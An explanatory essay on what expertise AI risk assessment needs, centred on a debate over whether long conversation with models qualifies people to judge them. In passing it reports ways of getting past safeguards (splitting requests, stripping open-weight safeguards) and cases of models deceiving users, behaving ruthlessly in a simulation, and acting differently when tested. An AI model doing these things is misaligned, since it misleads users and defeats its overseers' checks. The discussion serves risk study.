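# What expertise is needed to assess the risks of AI models, and whether using a model confers it

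## The question, and the kinds of expertise it involves

Assessing the risk of an AI model means judging how likely it is to contribute to serious harm, and how bad that harm would be. Companies do this before they release a model, some governments and independent testers do it too, and much public argument about AI is an informal version of it. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text and computer code and can increasingly carry out tasks on a computer on their own. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI in their daily lives. Many of them have opinions about how dangerous it is. Does using AI every day qualify them to hold those opinions?

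In *Is there a natural abstraction of good*, a written dialogue from 2026, Gabriel Alfour and David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, disagreed about a strong version of the claim that using models teaches people to assess them. Dalrymple thinks that some people with more than 1,000 hours of experience with language models, including himself, "can get a pretty good sense of a new model in about 2h". He means a sense of how far the model has grasped what it means to be good, which he thinks question-and-answer tests do not capture at all. Alfour replied that long exposure to anything changes a person's associations, tastes and sense of whose opinion matters, and that a model's output, unlike most experience, need not correspond to anything in the world. He therefore sees the thousand hours of experience as a reason for caution.

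### Why the builders cannot settle it

With most technology, people would settle such a dispute by asking the engineers. This works well for a bridge, because its design determines how it will behave and the engineer can predict one from the other. The engineer chose every beam, knows from tables what load the steel will bear, and can calculate, before anyone drives across, what weight would make the bridge collapse.

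A language model is a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. At the start, the weights are arbitrary and the output is gibberish. A training program gives the network some text, has it predict the next fragment of a word, compares the prediction with what came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. After a vast number of repetitions, the network can write fluent prose and working code. Developers then train it further on sample answers and graded attempts so that it follows instructions and refuses certain requests. Nobody writes down the steps by which the model does these things.

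OpenAI wrote in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that it designs the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge. Its researchers trained small models with most of the weights forced to zero, so that each unit had only a few dozen connections. They then traced how such a model closes a string of Python code with the right quotation mark, single or double. The model detects which kind opened the string and copies it to the end. Large parts of the computation remain unexplained, even though these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. This research is still far from showing whether a model would help someone break into a hospital's network.

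A language model is opaque, meaning that nobody, not even its builders, can work out from its design how it will behave. The builders still know a great deal, including what text went into training, which behaviours they rewarded, and what their own tests found. But to find out what the finished model does, they have to try it, as outsiders do. They also have a product to sell and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, incentives to keep important information to themselves. Their testimony is valuable, but it cannot settle the question as a structural calculation can.

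### Four judgements

People disagree over who is qualified partly because they treat risk assessment as a single skill. Assessing a model that might help somebody carry out a cyber attack, for example, involves at least four judgements, which call for different knowledge.

A model's capability is what it can do when it is well prompted and equipped, as it would be by a serious attacker. Here that means finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. In one competition that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The report's evidence stops in December 2025, so agents may have done better since. The judge must be able to tell a real vulnerability from a plausible description of one. The judge also needs skill in elicitation, which is the use of prompting, tools and training to bring out a model's best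 performance. A judge without this skill may get poor results from a capable model.

A model that can do something may still not do it. Suppose a company connects a model to its network and asks it to look for weaknesses. The model might keep to the machines it has permission to test, or it might move on to others when that would finish the job sooner. Which it does depends on its propensity, meaning what it tends to do when it could act in several ways. Assessing propensity takes skills like those of an experimental psychologist, who sets up situations that leave a real choice, varies one thing at a time, and notices when the subject behaves differently because someone is watching. Noticing this has become harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Dalrymple's claim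 is about propensity. In the Center for Humane Technology's interview *Have we trained AI to lie to itself*, he defended casual, unstructured exploration of new models partly because models increasingly recognise structured tests. Whatever he learns from two hours of this concerns the model's character, not whether it can write a working exploit.

The harm an AI model causes also depends largely on things outside the model, such as how many would-be attackers lacked only this kind of help, how quickly hospitals repair known flaws, and whether their defenders run the same model first. A risk model breaks the path from capability to harm into steps and gives each a likelihood. If an attacker must find a flaw, get in, and reach the valuable systems unnoticed, the chance of success is the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given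 both. An AI model that makes flaws easy to find changes little for attackers who could nearly always find one anyway, but a lot for those who were stuck at that step. Criminal groups and attackers associated with states already use general-purpose AI, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

Estimating those steps takes people who know how intrusions and hospital networks work, and they may know little about AI. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered subject knowledge indispensable, but added that the people who have it don't always understand how AI changes operations in their field. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to infer consequences from test scores among the questions on which the field lacks consensus, and names a range of people to work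 on it, from developers' safety teams and risk modellers to the people the systems affect.

The remaining judgement is whether the safeguards suffice. These include the refusals that developers train into a model, filters on inputs and outputs, account monitoring, and limits on who gets access. People practised in defeating such measures are well placed to judge them. Users can still sometimes obtain harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, so an attacker might ask for five harmless-looking scripts instead of one attack. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can run the model without being monitored and remove its safeguards more easily, and the developer cannot recall it. Whether safeguards suffice also depends on the answers to the other questions. For example, a filter that stops nine requests in ten may be enough against a bored teenager but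 nearly useless against an intelligence service that can ask a hundred times.

### Access and evaluation

What people can judge also depends on how much access they have to the model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) adapted terms from software testing to describe this. Black-box access means only being able to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access means being able to inspect or alter the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it runs. Grey-box access lies in between, and might include the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word. They added "outside-the-box" access, which covers material such as training data, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests.

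In the cyber case, a tester with black-box access who asks for an exploit and gets a refusal may not be able to tell whether the model lacks the skill or is only declining to show it. A tester with white-box access can train the refusal away and ask again. Ordinary users have black-box access, and professional testers from outside the company often do too. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers frequently get limited access, limited information and little time. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open which contexts call for more.

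An evaluation is a planned test of a model's capability or propensity, with a scoring rule that the tester fixes in advance. Informal probing, however clever, is not an evaluation, because the person decides afterwards which results were striking. It may still reveal something that no planned test was designed to find.

### Two tests of a claim to expertise

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, faced a similar problem about science in general. Certified scientists are not the only people with technical knowledge, so they needed a way to decide who else counts as an expert. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) began with the example of sociologists who study physicists. These sociologists start with no expertise in physics. After long contact with physicists, they gain interactional expertise, the ability to talk intelligently with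 them about their work, but they rarely gain contributory expertise, the skill to do the work itself.

Collins and Evans's central case is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in the north of England, where fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills. The farmers knew how their sheep grazed and how rainwater behaved on the fells, and they had farmed beside a nuclear plant for decades. The government's scientists were reluctant to listen to them. Collins and Evans count the farmers as contributory experts who in some respects knew more than the scientists, although none had a formal qualification in the subject.

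As the farmers' case shows, lacking a certificate does not disqualify a heavy user of language models from being an expert. But experience alone is not enough. Collins and Evans observe that someone may have enormous experience of lying in bed in the morning without being an expert at it, because anyone could do it as well at the first attempt. The user has to show that the hours produced a skill that others lack, and that the skill bears on the judgement in question. The same requirement applies to eminent scientists, who on this account belong with the general public outside their own specialisms.

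Interactional expertise comes from talking with the practitioners of a field, not from chatting with a model. An official who has spent years among security researchers may have it if she can follow their arguments and question them, even though she could not find a software flaw herself. Such people matter because one person can rarely make all four judgements. Collins and Evans argue that for two groups to pool their skills, only one of them needs interactional expertise in the other's field. They developed the scheme in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007) and returned to contributory expertise in *Expertise revisited II* after other scholars had taken up the concept.

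Psychology offers a different test. Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein studied how fire commanders make good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they report that they mostly agreed. They argue that skilled intuition is a form of recognition and requires two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can spot a dangerous infection before a blood test detects it, whereas people who pick individual stocks don't meet both. In "wicked" environments, the feedback itself misleads. An early twentieth-century physician correctly predicted which patients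 would develop typhoid, but only because he infected them by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients.

Confidence doesn't help tell these cases apart. Kahneman and Klein find that people feel sure of both sound and unsound intuitions, and that most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work but not others, without knowing exactly where their skill ends.

By this standard, daily use of a model can make someone an expert on its usefulness but not on its dangers. Users learn within minutes whether an answer was useful, for example by running the code. Someone who works this way for a year has probably learned a good deal about where a model invents facts and how to get better work out of it. But users get almost no feedback on harm. They will not hear about it if the same model helps a stranger break into a hospital's network, and they will most likely never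 see a behaviour that appears once in many thousands of conversations. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a behaviour of one may be absent from the next. A user can still feel as sure about a model's dangers as about its usefulness.

No profession has had repeated, prompt feedback on catastrophes caused by AI, so a security specialist's gut feeling about one also deserves suspicion. Specialists can answer that they rely on measurement and explicit reasoning, to which the two conditions do not directly apply, but this answer works only if the measurements and reasoning are good.

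People give five main answers to the question of who is qualified to assess the risks of AI models. The first is that long and varied conversation with models builds a skill in judging them that formal tests cannot replace. The second is that knowledge of an opaque system is scattered among its many users, so no small group of experts can hold it. Third, researchers who study model internals may say that only someone who examines weights and activations can tell what produces a behaviour, and so whether it will persist. Fourth, specialists in testing say the essential qualification is training in how to design evaluations, elicit a model's best performance and interpret the scores. Fifth, people who work in biology, security or risk analysis can reply that the harm happens in their fields, so an assessor must know those fields and be able to trace the steps that lead to the harm.

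## The claim that long conversation with models gives expertise in judging them

David Dalrymple spent several years planning for AI systems whose character would hardly matter, so nobody would need to judge them by talking to them. Until recently he directed Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government-funded research agency ARIA. He describes the plan in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 podcast interview with Nathan Labenz. Engineers would keep unsafe AI in a sealed container, like uranium, and take out only work that came with a mathematical proof that it met a specification. If they wanted a face mask, they would give the system a ranked list of perhaps fifty criteria, down to the smoothness of the curves, so that only one design could be best and the system could hide nothing in it.

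Dalrymple now thinks character matters a great deal and that he can perceive it. Since GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, he has probed new language models to see whether they were getting wise. His answer was no up to OpenAI's o3, which he calls a pathological liar. It became a tentative yes with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both from 2025. He thinks Anthropic went backwards with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and recovered with Fable 5.

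His estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe for humanity has also fallen, from above 70% in 2022 to under 5%. It was 5–8% in Vals and davidad's January 2026 dialogue, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*.

Davidad believes he perceives a "natural abstraction" of goodness, a concept that any sufficiently capable learner would arrive at, whatever its origins. In his dialogue with Alfour, he compares it to the integral in calculus, which aliens would need much the same techniques as we do to compute. He thinks language models grasped the concept somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He still agrees with Alfour that they often try to deceive their users, and he would not trust them with critical tasks. But a model can grasp the concept and still behave badly, just as a student who has understood differentiation still makes mistakes in an exam. Those mistakes differ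 from the ones made by a student who hasn't understood it, and practice is more likely to correct them.

### Why talk to a model when one could test it

Dalrymple has a low opinion of the existing tests for this quality. He says Anthropic's misalignment score is only loosely related to it. He learns something from realistic trials, such as putting a model in charge of a vending machine, but finds the results very hard to interpret without also talking to the model. He also thinks scientific methods are badly suited to moral questions because they depend on repeatable conditions and observation from outside.

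Long conversation can reveal behavior that a test with fixed questions misses, because the test covers only what its designer thought of. In conversation, the questioner can follow up an odd answer, return to a subject from another angle, and check whether the model still follows a principle it stated thirty messages earlier. Someone who has done this with dozens of models also knows what behavior is ordinary, and so notices when a model does something new. Evaluation awareness is another reason not to rely on tests alone, since a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

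Labenz described a case from Andon Labs, which runs simulated businesses with AI models in charge. By his account, the lab found that Claude behaved ruthlessly and OpenAI's GPT played fair, although he thinks most heavy users would call Claude the best-behaved model. The result bothered Dalrymple for a couple of days. His explanation is that Anthropic, alone among the big developers, tells Claude during part of its training that it is in an evaluation and that breaking things there is helpful. The aim is to give Claude an excuse for cheating so that it doesn't learn to cheat in general. Dalrymple suspects Claude learned that evaluations are games in which the rules don't count.

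If Dalrymple is right, the simulation gave a misleading picture of how Claude treats real suppliers, and the people who had talked to it judged it more accurately. They would still have missed a danger, since a Claude that mistook a real business for a game might be ruthless there too. Dalrymple admits that he can't prove his explanation, which he came up with only after seeing the result. But if it is correct, a copy of Claude that Anthropic trained without those messages should play less ruthlessly.

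### How he goes about it

Dalrymple starts out unsure whether what a model tells him is true and whether the model in any firm sense believes it. He also warns against refusing on principle to credit models with beliefs or preferences. He thinks this refusal explains their output poorly and leads people who insist on it into convoluted reasoning. He then comes up with rival explanations for what he has seen and looks for output that would distinguish between them.

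He gets such output by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Alternatively, he takes one checkpoint and varies the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. In both cases he keeps the rest of the conversation the same. Suppose a model speaks warmly about honesty. If the warmth disappears under a different system prompt, it came largely from the original prompt. If an earlier checkpoint doesn't show it in the same conversation, later training probably produced it.

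In the podcast he advises beginners to use OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models without the usual system prompts, and to write a very short prompt of their own. They then ask the model what it is like to have that prompt and what else it would want in it, and revise the prompt together one step at a time. He thinks $50 is enough for an interesting experience. He also advises them to be curious and never to try to catch the model out. He says that a capable model talking to a stranger with no system prompt has good reason to suspect a test, and that it stays guarded until the stranger has shown real interest for about a dozen turns. After that, he says, they can ask their deepest questions.

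Comparing checkpoints is close to an experiment, but persisting in a friendly way for a dozen turns is not, because it pushes the model towards a certain kind of answer. A model that had only learned to match the user's tone would also give that answer.

An experiment that Dalrymple describes shows how differently people can interpret a model's answers. Cameron Berg, who studies what models report about their own experience, asked several versions of Claude whether there was anything it was like to be them. He then told them not to hedge, whatever they had replied, and scored the second answer. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 almost always began by professing uncertainty and then said yes. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 stayed uncertain. Dalrymple takes this as a measurable sign that the later models are worse, but someone who thinks uncertainty is the honest answer would call them better.

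### What the estimate of catastrophe rests on

Even a perfect reading of today's models would justify only part of the fall in Dalrymple's estimate. He divides the remaining 5% into five dangers of roughly one percentage point each:

- He may be wrong that capable minds tend towards wisdom.
- Solar farms may outcompete agriculture for land, leaving people without food.
- Somebody may use AI to make a biological weapon.
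- A government may strike first with a military AI.
- Two powerful but violent coalitions may go to war.

Only one of the possibilities, that he is wrong about wisdom, concerns what he learns in conversation. To estimate the probability of the others, he needs knowledge of disease, land use and military strategy, which he doesn't gain by spending a thousand hours with language models. He also sees a 20–30% chance that power ends up concentrated in a way that is somewhat dystopian but not catastrophic.

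Dalrymple also has some published evidence for his view of the models. Researchers trained a model on examples of insecure code and found that it then praised Hitler when asked about politics, an effect they call emergent misalignment. Dalrymple infers that good traits occur together in a model, as do bad ones, so a model with bad aims would show them in its behaviour, as he thinks o3 did. But he told The Cognitive Revolution that such evidence was "not as significant as my non empirical vibes". His confidence is based mainly on his conversations with models, so its reliability depends on whether those conversations have impaired his judgement.

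### How conversation changes the person who judges

Alfour argues that people come to share the associations and tastes of whatever they spend their time with, and that clever and detached people are no exception. He adds that a language model's answers depend heavily on how a person asks. Different people therefore draw out contradictory answers, each close to the asker's own psychology and vocabulary, and people who can't get answers that make sense to them give up.

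This selection could mislead everyone even if nobody was deluded. Suppose a hundred people set out to study models by talking to them, and only the thirty who find the models congenial keep going. After a thousand hours, those thirty might well agree that the models have a good character. Their agreement would be weak evidence about the models, because it would largely reflect who had stayed.

Dalrymple accepts that he has changed. He says he deliberately amplified the change to get more information out of the models, and that they adapt to him much faster than he adapts to them. He thinks they strengthen the parts of a personality that don't depend on the chance circumstances of that person's life, while Alfour thinks they strengthen the parts that have lost touch with reality.

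They also disagree about whether checking beliefs against observation can help. Dalrymple says that he adjusts quickly when his beliefs conflict with what he observes. Alfour says that communists and libertarians have told him the same in complete good faith. He argues that evidence is seldom clear enough to force someone to give up a belief, and that a person can nearly always keep one by adding a small qualification.

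When Dalrymple said that talking to models had restored his old belief in a natural concept of goodness, Alfour answered that he and others had expected this. If they had, Dalrymple's renewed belief is weak evidence that the models understand goodness. For example, if someone like him would be convinced nine times in ten by models that understood goodness, and eight times in ten by models that were only agreeable, then learning that he is convinced should raise an observer's probability that the models understand goodness only from 50% to about 53%.

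His unfavourable verdicts help his case, because a person whom the models had simply won over would be less likely to criticise some of them. His verdict on o3 is more useful than the one on Opus 4.7 and 4.8, because other people can check whether a model lies about its work. Part of his complaint about those two is that too much training on test results spoiled their personality, and a person who had grown used to a certain kind of companion might make the same complaint.

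The two men continued the discussion in the comments under the *Dialogue*. Dalrymple wrote that since 2024 some models had been able to reshape people, including readers of LessWrong, the forum that published the exchange. He had once stopped using models for a week and talked to other people before deciding whether to continue. He advised insisting on honesty and learning to detect and push back against ever subtler deceptions. Alfour called this advice harmful because someone who pushes back until she notices no more lies cannot tell whether the lies have stopped or have become too subtle for her. He would be more impressed if she objected to a couple of lies and no subtler ones followed.

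Dalrymple replied that he had never claimed the deceptions stop, and that he still sees subtle ones every day. He blames them on training in which a less intelligent judge controls the rewards of a more intelligent system, and believes he can perceive something much more truth-seeking beneath them.

This is the weakest point in his case. If he treats honest behaviour as evidence of what a model is really like, but deceptive behaviour as only a fault in its training, then no amount of deception could count as evidence against his view. He did count deception against o3, though. For others to be able to check his judgement, he would have to say beforehand how much deception, and of what kind, would change his mind about a model he likes.

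### ELIZA and LaMDA

The worry that conversation with a program can mislead people is older than language models. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out phrases the user had typed and turning them into questions. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he recalled that his secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. ELIZA was too simple for the impression it made to be correct. The case shows that even a simple program can give people a false impression, but it leaves open whether their impressions of current models, which are vastly more complicated, are sometimes correct.

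Blake Lemoine's case is closer to Dalrymple's. Lemoine was a Google engineer who had been testing LaMDA, one of the company's language models, for biased speech. In 2022 he concluded from long conversations that it was sentient, and he published a transcript to show why. Google rejected the claim and later fired him. He had spent far more time with LaMDA than most of his critics, but a transcript could not settle whether the model was sentient, since a model trained on human writing might well produce moving remarks about its inner life whether or not it had one. Dalrymple improves on Lemoine's approach by comparing many models and varying their instructions, but he has the same difficulty convincing people who weren't part of the conversations.

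### Misled, or fond of the models

Dalrymple named one other person with the same ability, a pseudonymous writer called janus who is known for long and unusual explorations of language models. Other people concerned with AI safety have argued online about what has happened to the two. Some argue that either the models have fooled two of the people who know them best, which would be alarming, or the two are right and the technical problem of making AI systems good is close to solved.

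A more mundane possibility is that Dalrymple has learned something true but is too confident about how widely it applies. The models' good conduct may be the result of hard work by safety researchers, who would then have to continue that work. It may also not survive the next big change in how companies build models, in which case even an accurate judgement of the present ones would soon be out of date.

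Fondness seems more likely than deceit to distort an assessor's judgment. People who devote themselves to a subject often come to love it and play down what is ugly about it, as some military history enthusiasts do with war, though they still know far more about it than the rest of us. An assessor who has grown fond of a model could be excellent at describing its behavior but unreliable at judging its overall safety. It would therefore make sense to ask her which of two checkpoints is more evasive and have someone else decide whether either is safe.

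The same worry applies to people who work at AI companies. They may talk all day to models that outsiders haven't seen, then compare impressions with colleagues who have done the same. If ten of them agree about a model's character, their opinions may not be independent.

Sceptics have asked for evidence that long practice gives people a special feel for models, in the form of results a stranger could recognise, such as better software, art, or jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards). Admirers of janus's circle credit it with remarkable prompting, but when a sceptic asked for its leading jailbreaks, a defender could not immediately give any. Skilled prompting also matters less than it used to, because developers now train models to give good work to anyone who asks.

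The circle's strongest claim to a practical skill is that it can explain why a model works badly for a particular user. For example, janus holds that Opus 4.7 does worse for people who are hostile to it. Anyone could test that by giving the model the same programming tasks in friendly and hostile wording and comparing how many it completes. If the prediction held, it would show real knowledge of models, but not quite what Dalrymple claims, because a person could be very good at getting work out of a model and still misjudge its character.

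Dalrymple concedes that his evidence is "so empirical as opposed to rigorous that I can't even transfer the evidence". He doesn't think the models have fooled him, but he says listeners would be wrong to adopt his view just because he is convinced of it. In late 2024 he discouraged people from investigating models as he does. He has since come to recommend it, as his recipe for beginners shows, but in January 2026 he still wanted some people to keep away from models in case the models are corrupting everyone else's judgement. He told Alfour that he would have stayed away himself if his main concern had been to keep his own thinking clear. He went ahead because he thought that humanity's handling of AI mattered more, and that he was unusually well suited to understanding what goes on inside the models.

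Taken together, Dalrymple's and Alfour's accounts leave neither users nor abstainers well placed to judge models. Dalrymple holds that people who abstain from long conversations with models lack the experience that would convince them, while Alfour holds that people who have had that experience are the wrong ones to weigh it.

### What a prediction could settle

A neonatal nurse who senses an infection doesn't need to explain how she knows, because a blood test soon shows whether she was right. If Dalrymple's forecasts could be checked in a similar way, it would matter much less that he can't pass on his evidence.

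Part of this claim could be tested. Researchers could give experienced users and beginners two hours each with an unfamiliar model, without naming its maker, and have them write down forecasts of its behaviour, such as how often it will falsely report having run a test, or whether it will point out an error that favours its user. A third group would make the same forecasts from published test scores alone. The researchers would then measure the model's behaviour in situations that no forecaster had seen. If the experienced users did better than both other groups, they would have shown a skill, even if they couldn't explain it.

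To meet Alfour's objection, the researchers could include two checkpoints that are equally pleasant to talk to, one of them trained to deceive its users in some circumstances. Forecasters could not then tell the two apart by how much they liked them. The forecasters should also work alone, because people who have read each other's work for years may agree because of that shared reading.

Dalrymple's evidence falls well short of this. He told Alfour that he had sensed a jump in the pace of AI progress in 2024 before it could be measured, and that later measurements supported him. This is his own account, and it concerns what models can do rather than their character. Berg's experiment found a difference between the models Dalrymple liked and those he didn't, but it scored what they said about themselves, not how they acted.

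When Alfour asked what his impressions captured in the real world, Dalrymple forecast that within a few years people would broadly recognise some models as safe and effective in mental health care. Near the end of the *Dialogue* he added that the confusion over classic moral dilemmas would largely dissolve by 2032. Alfour thought this was too far from present reality to bet on. Both forecasts will take years to check and are loosely worded, and either could come true for reasons unrelated to a natural concept of goodness.

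Dalrymple does want better evidence. The work he recommended to Vals and davidad's readers included tools that could measure such impressions by examining the inside of a model. It also included randomised trials, in which researchers would place different AI agents among people in situations that resemble high-stakes ones and compare what happened.

Dalrymple's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is lowered most by his belief that models will keep converging towards goodness as they become more powerful and take over more of their own improvement. No two-hour forecast could test that belief, and a person can't practise the judgement on a series of past cases. Dalrymple did say that a big warning incident, different in kind from human misuse, might revive support for slowing AI down. It could convince people that they had been wrong to grow more optimistic and that there is a "sharp left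 turn" after all, meaning a point where a system's abilities suddenly outrun whatever had kept its behaviour good. He thinks this conceivable but unlikely.

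## The claim that knowledge of opaque systems is spread among many users

Dalrymple relies on the judgement of a few people with unusually long experience of language models. Another view requires much less of each person. A model is opaque even to the company that trained it, so nobody has a full list of what it can do. People find out by trying it on particular tasks, and they can judge the results only if they know the task. A tax accountant can judge its tax advice, and a roofer can judge its estimate of what a roof will cost. No company employs testers from every trade, so most of the knowledge about a model is spread in small pieces among its users, and somebody has to collect it.

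Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, has made a similar argument since 2023. He holds that the AI companies don't know what they have built or which tasks it suits best. In July 2023 he complained that they had published no user guides, so people had to learn from influencers on Twitter. He called this "documentation-by-rumor", a remark the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog.

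### From finding uses to finding dangers

Mollick's main example comes from his own work as a teacher. He gave a model two short prompts, one asking it to act as a tutor and the other asking for frameworks for solving a problem. His teaching experience let him see at once that the frameworks were passable and the tutoring was bad. The tutoring relied on knowledge that students might not have, and its questions were about what they needed to learn when they should have been about what they already knew. A programmer who had never taught might have accepted this first attempt, but Mollick could see what was missing and write instructions that supplied it. By his account, Google later compared a version of his prompt with a model it had trained for education, and the two did about equally well on most measures.

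Mollick also argues, following his former teacher Eric von Hippel, that research and development is expensive because it involves so much trial and error, but that people who are already doing a task can experiment with little extra effort. A manager who has to write a job advertisement, for example, can try five prompts and lose only ten minutes. Mollick concludes that companies should look for good uses of AI among their ordinary employees, not in the IT department, and should reward people for sharing what they find.

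All of this concerns the useful things models can do, but part of it also applies to dangers. A model's harmful abilities are as opaque as its useful ones, and people can recognise some kinds of harm from their own work, as a pharmacist would notice a fatal dose in a model's advice. Mollick also recommends keeping an "impossibility list" of tasks that models almost manage, and trying them again whenever a new model comes out. An assessor could use a list of harmful tasks in the same way.

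The argument that users can experiment with little extra effort applies less well to dangerous uses, because it holds only for things people already do, and hardly anyone tries to make nerve agents at work. A user who wanted to know whether a model could help with that would have to test it deliberately, without pay, and perhaps break the law. Users also have less incentive to share what they find. An employee who finds a good use for a model benefits immediately, whereas an honest person who finds a dangerous use gains little and a criminal has every reason to keep it secret.

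A company can profit from one good use of a model without knowing about the others, but an assessor who wants to call the model safe needs to know that no serious danger remains. If a million users report no serious dangers, the model may be harmless, or none of the users may have looked for any.

Mollick himself doubts that people check AI answers carefully. In July 2024 he warned companies about systems that answer questions from a firm's own documents. He expected that users would not verify the answers or consider that the AI might try to persuade them. Later that year he wrote that AI is often most useful to people who are already expert enough to spot its mistakes. But many people turn to a chatbot because they don't know the subject, so their satisfaction with its answers is weak evidence that the answers were right.

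### What farmers and patients knew

Sociologists of science found laypeople correcting experts long before there were language models. Collins and Evans took their example of the Cumbrian sheep farmers from Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), which draws on long interviews with the farmers. In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the hills. Officials called the effects negligible, but on 20 June they banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks, then extended the ban indefinitely. Wynne counts over 4,000 British farms under restriction, while *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* gives about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep, a fifth of the national flock.

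The scientists had expected the contamination to fall quickly because they knew how caesium behaves in alkaline clay, which binds it so that plants can't take it up. But the soil in the Cumbrian hills is acid peat. The caesium stayed mobile there, so the grass kept taking it up and the lambs kept eating it.

The farmers knew about sheep and grazing. The scientists wanted to test whether spreading bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on the ground would help, so they fenced sheep into plots with different amounts of it. The farmers told them that sheep used to roaming the open fells would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly gave up the experiment for the reason the farmers had given. Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner grass of the valleys, but any farmer there knew that valley grass was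 so scarce that the flocks would strip it within days.

But the farmers did not discover the most important mistake, which was about the soil. The government needed a different kind of scientist for that. Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had known about the mistake at the time and had warned the government.

The farmers were also only partly right about where the caesium came from. Many of them blamed Sellafield, the nuclear plant next door, which had a long record of secrecy about a fire there in 1957. One farmer observed that the worst contamination lay where the steam from the cooling towers met the fells. Scientists answered that the proportions of two forms of caesium clearly showed it came from Chernobyl. They later admitted that only about half of it did, and that the rest came from other sources, including the 1957 fire and nuclear weapons tests. The farmers' distrust had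 led them to a real gap in the official account, but distrust was not enough to work out how much caesium came from each source, and those who thought none of it came from Chernobyl were wrong.

American AIDS activists in the 1980s had knowledge that researchers needed even more directly. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how researchers testing new drugs wanted clean data, so they turned away patients who took other medicines or whose laboratory results fell outside a set range. The activists knew that some patients lied to get into a trial and that others secretly took other drugs once they were in. Terry Sutton, who was trying to save his sight, could not join a trial because he had already taken a different drug for the same infection. His roommate put off treatment so that he would still be eligible when a better trial came along. The rules meant to keep the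 data clean were making them less reliable, and this could easily be missing from a trial's official records.

The activists won broader entry rules, more varied groups of subjects, and permission for patients to take other medicines during trials, partly by learning the researchers' language. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, spent a night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for his fellow activists. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that he would have punished a medical student for a talk as inaccurate as Harrington's first one, but that Harrington later became an important contributor. Harrington had acquired what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise. The activists also had allies among specialists in clinical trials, who had been arguing for years about whether trials should resemble a laboratory experiment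 or ordinary medical practice.

Epstein describes how the activists' success led to a growing division between the "lay expert" activists, who sat on committees with the researchers, and the "lay lay" activists, who didn't. Some of the leaders came to support the stricter trials they had once attacked. One activist later said that she had represented activists and never people with AIDS in general.

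The farmers knew hill farming and the activists knew what it was like to be a patient in a trial, but neither case shows that the public knows best. Collins and Evans say that their theory sometimes supports more public involvement and sometimes less, and they separate expertise from the political right to a say. People may have a right to vote on whether their hospital uses an AI model even if they know nothing about its failures. Living beside a hazard doesn't guarantee knowledge of it either. According to Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical review of a later book modelled on Wynne's work, the local people interviewed for the book had great difficulty understanding the science and rarely knew where to find reliable information.

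### Users who audited algorithms

The same thing has happened with software. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) studied cases in which people noticed harmful behaviour in a system during normal use and then investigated it. The best-known case began in September 2020, when a university researcher complained on Twitter that Zoom, the video-call program, had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. He posted a picture of the two of them side by side. Twitter automatically cropped wide pictures for its previews, and the preview showed only the researcher, who was the lighter-skinned of the two. He swapped the two sides of the picture and posted it again, and the preview still showed only him.

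Other users then ran tests. One put the white senator Mitch McConnell at one end of a long picture and Barack Obama at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that the program might be choosing McConnell's red tie over Obama's blue one, so another test swapped the ties, but the preview still showed McConnell. People also tried different backgrounds, levels of contrast, cartoon characters and dogs. Twitter said it had tested the program for bias before using it, but it promised to rely less on machine learning for cropping and to give users more control.

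Shen and colleagues give another example of a fault that specialists missed. A product team spent months removing racial and gender bias from a program that captions pictures. After the release, users whose backgrounds differed from the team's noticed a bias it hadn't thought of, which was that the program labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

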